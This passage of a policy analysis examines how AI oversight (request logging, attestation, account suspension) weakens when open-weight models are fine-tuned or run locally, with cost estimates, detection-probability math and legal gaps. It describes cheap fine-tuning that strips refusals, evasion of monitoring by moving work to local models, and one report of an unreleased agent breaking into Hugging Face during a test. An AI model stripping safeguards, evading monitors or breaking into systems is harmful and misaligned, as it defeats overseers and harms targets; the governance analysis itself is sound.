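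Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour, can remove another layer of protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing under 20 cents, undermined a model's safety training. The experiment used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI, unlike the developer of a model that users download and run themselves, can inspect the training examples and suspend the account.

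Ansari finds that fine-tuning defeats refusals the developer trained into the weights, but controls outside the model can survive. A company serving the fine-tuned model can still screen its output with a separate filter and cut off the customer. Someone who fine-tunes a model and self-hosts it escapes all of these controls.

### Three mechanisms in six places

Request tracing, attestation and the off-switch show how differently the mechanisms depend on where a model runs.

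*Request tracing* monitors use by tying each request to an account, but it has gaps even at the largest companies. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded from them.

*Attestation* lets a protected part of a chip prove what software the machine is running. iPhones require this proof before they send a request to Private Cloud Compute. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support attestation, but none of the four services in Ansari's study offers it for ordinary model requests.

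The *off-switch* is a form of enforcement that lets a provider suspend a customer or withdraw a model.

| Where the model runs | Request tracing | Attestation | Off-switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own service | Works | Possible | Works for a customer or a whole model |
| A cloud company hosting an open-weight model | Works if the host keeps logs | Possible | Works only at that host |
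| A rented cloud machine | Shows the customer and the hours, but no requests | Possible if the customer cooperates | Closes the account but cannot block one model |
| An organisation's own servers | Only the organisation has the logs | Possible on recent chips | Only the organisation controls it |
| A consumer graphics card | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A phone or laptop's built-in model | Fails for requests handled on the device | The platform company can check its own software | Works while the device is online |

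Request tracing mostly ends once inference moves to a rented machine. An off-switch is less precise there, and outsiders can't use one on an organisation's own servers. Attestation could extend furthest, because a suitable chip can produce a proof wherever it is. But the proof is only useful if someone demands it, and nobody is in a position to demand it from a person with a gaming PC. Two governments that had agreed on limits could demand attestation from each other's data centres, and Ansari considers it most useful in such agreements.

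### Three conditions for escaping oversight

The argument that local inference undercuts oversight depends on three conditions. A model capable enough to cause concern must be available to download, it must run on hardware that nobody monitors, and the people who might cause harm must use it. If any condition fails for a particular kind of harm, the company serving the model or the one renting out the machine can still intervene.

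**A dangerous enough model is downloadable.** For propaganda, this has been true since at least 2025, when the CopyCop network was probably using modified Llama models. For hacking, it depends on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. In June, Kimi K2.7 already matched the behaviour that had alarmed the government, but no open model matched the full ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

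Open models kept improving over the summer. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026) calls it the first Chinese model to pass Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a leading programming leaderboard. Programming skill helps with hacking, but such leaderboards don't test whether a model can break into a network.

A model can also cross the level of concern after its release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a growing part of AI progress may come from improvements outside the base model, which would make rules aimed at the model less effective. For example, a better harness can turn last year's model into a more capable hacking agent. The developer may have tested the model honestly and found it safe, but it cannot take the weights back when the tools improve.

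Inference outside the cloud runs on hardware that nobody monitors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that releasing a model's weights does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale still takes specialised chips that few can afford. Whether this limit protects anyone depends on how much computation a given harm requires.

Epoch AI puts the cost of a working Firefox exploit at roughly $1,000. At $12 per million output tokens, the estimated cost of agent work with Kimi K2.6, that buys about 83 million output tokens. The $43,000 cluster of Macs in the break-even table generates 40 tokens a second, so it would need 24 days to produce that many, plus the time to read its prompts. The data-centre rack in Epoch AI's model would need less than four minutes. An individual with the Mac cluster could therefore produce about one exploit a month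 unobserved, but an attack that needed hundreds within a few days would still require a data centre.

Planning a biological weapon probably takes far fewer tokens than an automated search for exploits, so any machine that can hold the model in memory is fast enough for it.

The evidence is weakest on whether the people of concern run models outside the cloud, because threat reports mostly cover people who use hosted models. Bans can push people towards more permissive models, as happened in the chikungunya case.

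The answers differ so much between harms that a single verdict on local AI would be misleading.

| Kind of misuse | Is a capable model downloadable? | Can it run unwatched? | Do the people of concern use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda and simple fraud | Yes | Yes, on a laptop | Yes, in at least one large network |
| Exploits for published software flaws | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Unknown |
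| Hacking at the level of Mythos 5 | Not in June 2026, uncertain since | Probably only on a server | State groups still seek out hosted models |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Yes, if a capable model exists | Unknown, though known cases used hosted models |

### What the overall share affects

None of the three conditions depends on how much of the world's AI use is private. If *D* people plan serious harm with AI and a fraction *h* of them run their own models, then *D* × *h* of them are invisible to serving companies, however everyone else uses AI. More summaries generated on phones could raise the private share of requests from 7% to 24% without hiding any of these people. The share could also be well below 1% and still include a group planning serious harm on its own server.

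For common, less severe harms, however, the share matters directly. A law requiring every serving company to check users' ages or filter advice on self-harm would cover 95 to 97% of output tokens under the middle estimate for mid-2026, depending on how much self-hosting happens on rented machines. If half of all use became private, the law would cover about half as large a share.

A higher private share would also weaken statistical monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests. Suppose an operation sends *n* requests, a fraction *v* of them goes to a hosted model, and the company's filter flags each of those with probability *p*. The chance of at least one flag is

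$$1-(1-p)^{nv}$$

If each request sent to a hosted model has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one is 63% when all 1,000 requests go to that model. It falls to 39% if half of them move to a local model and to 10% if nine in ten do. Operations that combine hosted and local models, like the surveillance project in Mali, become harder to notice as more of the work moves to local models.

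It also becomes harder to learn from mistakes. A serious error that occurs once in ten million requests would have occurred about 8,300 times a day on hosted models in mid-2026 and about 190 times a day on private servers. A serving company can spot the pattern and correct it for all its customers, as Anthropic did with the flaw that Amazon found. The 190 cases would be scattered across thousands of organisations, and perhaps none of them would see the error twice in a month. Ansari suggests borrowing from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of rare side effects, and from aviation, where accident investigators do not assign blame. Organisations with private servers could take part in such a system without giving anyone access to their requests.

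### Is the chokepoint obsolete?

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models have already made control through a few large companies partly obsolete. Before the current models came out, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warned that small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open models would challenge oversight built around large computing clusters.

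*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that frontier capability will eventually be available almost everywhere if each increase in training computation brings a smaller gain than the last. Those diminishing returns would shrink the advantage of very large models over cheap ones. Benchmark results give this limited support so far, because on most measures models that run on a gaming graphics card trail the frontier by about as many months as they did in 2025.

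Alexander seems right to say "partly". The chokepoint is now of little use against propaganda, but almost all AI output still passes through it, and state hackers still take risks to get through it.

Gomes makes a different objection, that restricting open models moves the risk to places where it is harder to see. Countries without advanced chips depend on open weights to build their own AI, and Gomes expects them to turn to informal channels and foreign providers if they lose access. The evidence that this happens is mixed. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in eight months, which shows that buyers work around chip controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. But those employees were using hosted services, so the survey is evidence of people evading rules rather than moving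 to private hardware.

Displacement also has to be large to defeat a restriction. A rule that stops nine misusers and pushes a tenth to where they are harder to catch has still reduced misuse. Gomes's case is strongest where legitimate users depend on open models and determined misusers can easily get them despite the restriction.

Defenders of central oversight reply that it gives people time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level on the same budget. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new capabilities first. If they and the government find a dangerous capability early, others can prepare before it spreads.

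A simple version of this reasoning gives the length of the head start. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with a budget *r* times smaller catches up after

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

Barnett cites estimates of *g* between 3 and 60. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be 4.2 years behind if *g* is 3 and 1.1 years behind if it is 60.

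Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Falling training costs alone don't explain such a short gap. Well-funded companies train these open models and release the weights, and some also train on the outputs of closed models. How long closed models stay ahead therefore depends more on what a few developers decide to release than on how fast training gets cheaper.

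The policy analyst Anton Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if an open model stays four months behind the leading models, every defensive measure has to be ready within that time, because everyone in the world then gets the capability. Four months is enough for some defences. Anthropic trained and tested its new filter in under three weeks, and a browser maker can send out a security update within days. But four months is far too short to replace old software in hospitals or to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

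### How the law treats published weights

The EU's AI Act does not ban open-weight models. It exempts those under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, so the largest training set that stays below the threshold is

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times \text{active parameters}}$$

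A developer can train a model with 27 billion parameters on up to 62 trillion tokens without crossing the threshold, not counting the computation used in later training. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Even Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active parameters, could be trained on 52 trillion. Models that run on a gaming card will therefore often fall below the threshold for the strictest duties, and some that need a server may too.

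The rules on modified models have a bigger gap. As Gomes points out, the European Commission's guidelines make someone who changes a model responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant, which they measure mainly by computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and removing refusals takes far less. A company that sells a product built on the altered model may still be liable for the harm it causes, but that liability does little to deter an anonymous user.

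The release of Kimi K3 revived talk in the United States of banning Chinese open models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. Much of American industry opposed a ban. Huxiu describes an open letter from 179 start-ups and another that 133 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had signed by 28 July. OpenAI had added its name, but Anthropic had not.

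By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes narrower measures: bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic to stop others copying their models' answers.

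The export controls used in June are also poorly suited to open models, because US export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can already obtain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right points. Chips are one such point, since a government can restrict them before a developer has trained a model.

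Banning American companies from hosting Chinese models could reduce oversight. Huxiu reports that these models have accounted for as much as 46% of the tokens used in the United States. Most of the tokens in such counts go through hosts that can read the requests. If a ban took effect, a company with its own servers could download the same weights and run them where no outside host could read the requests, as we would expect from Gomes's argument.

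### Controls before and after inference

**Release decisions.** Controls on an open model are most effective before its developer publishes the weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the full weights eleven days later. Until then, Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model. A longer gap would give outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities in a model that people are already using. But the developer has to agree to wait, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that American and European regulators cannot easily compel.

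**Safeguards in the weights.** Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still stops people who use it unmodified, but not anyone willing to fine-tune it for a few minutes or download a version that someone else has already altered. Gomes reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that current methods of making weights resistant to tampering are insufficient.

**Model hubs and software maintainers.** Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025 and employs the core team behind llama.cpp. Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model or versions with their refusals stripped out, and the llama.cpp team could decline to support a new design. Either step would slow casual users and make the files harder to find. Neither would stop a group that already has a copy, since other sites host models and anyone can modify llama.cpp. Removing a model would work best in the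 first hours after its release, before many people have downloaded the files.

Gomes wants to move control from the weights to the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. Barnett proposes that new AI chips should work only if they securely report their location, and that governments should limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services. Keeping chips in large data centres would preserve cloud providers' control over the machines they rent out, but it would take away the independence that Gomes considers the main benefit of open models for poorer countries.

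Neither proposal does much about machines that people already own. Existing gaming cards and Macs lack these mechanisms and will keep working for years. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show how it is used, because a chip in a registered office can run any model its owner has downloaded. Barnett concedes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which could be prohibitively difficult. Barnett would therefore rather stop the training of such models than try to control their use.

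**Defences at the target.** Some protections work wherever the attacker's model runs. A company that installs security updates quickly is safe from exploits for the flaws they fix. In the Firefox case, the dangerous period was between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and Mozilla can shorten that interval. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences without knowing whether the customer used AI.

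Open models can help defenders too. In July an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A defender with a local model can examine an attack without sending confidential records to another company, and can keep using the model when a government orders a hosted one offline.
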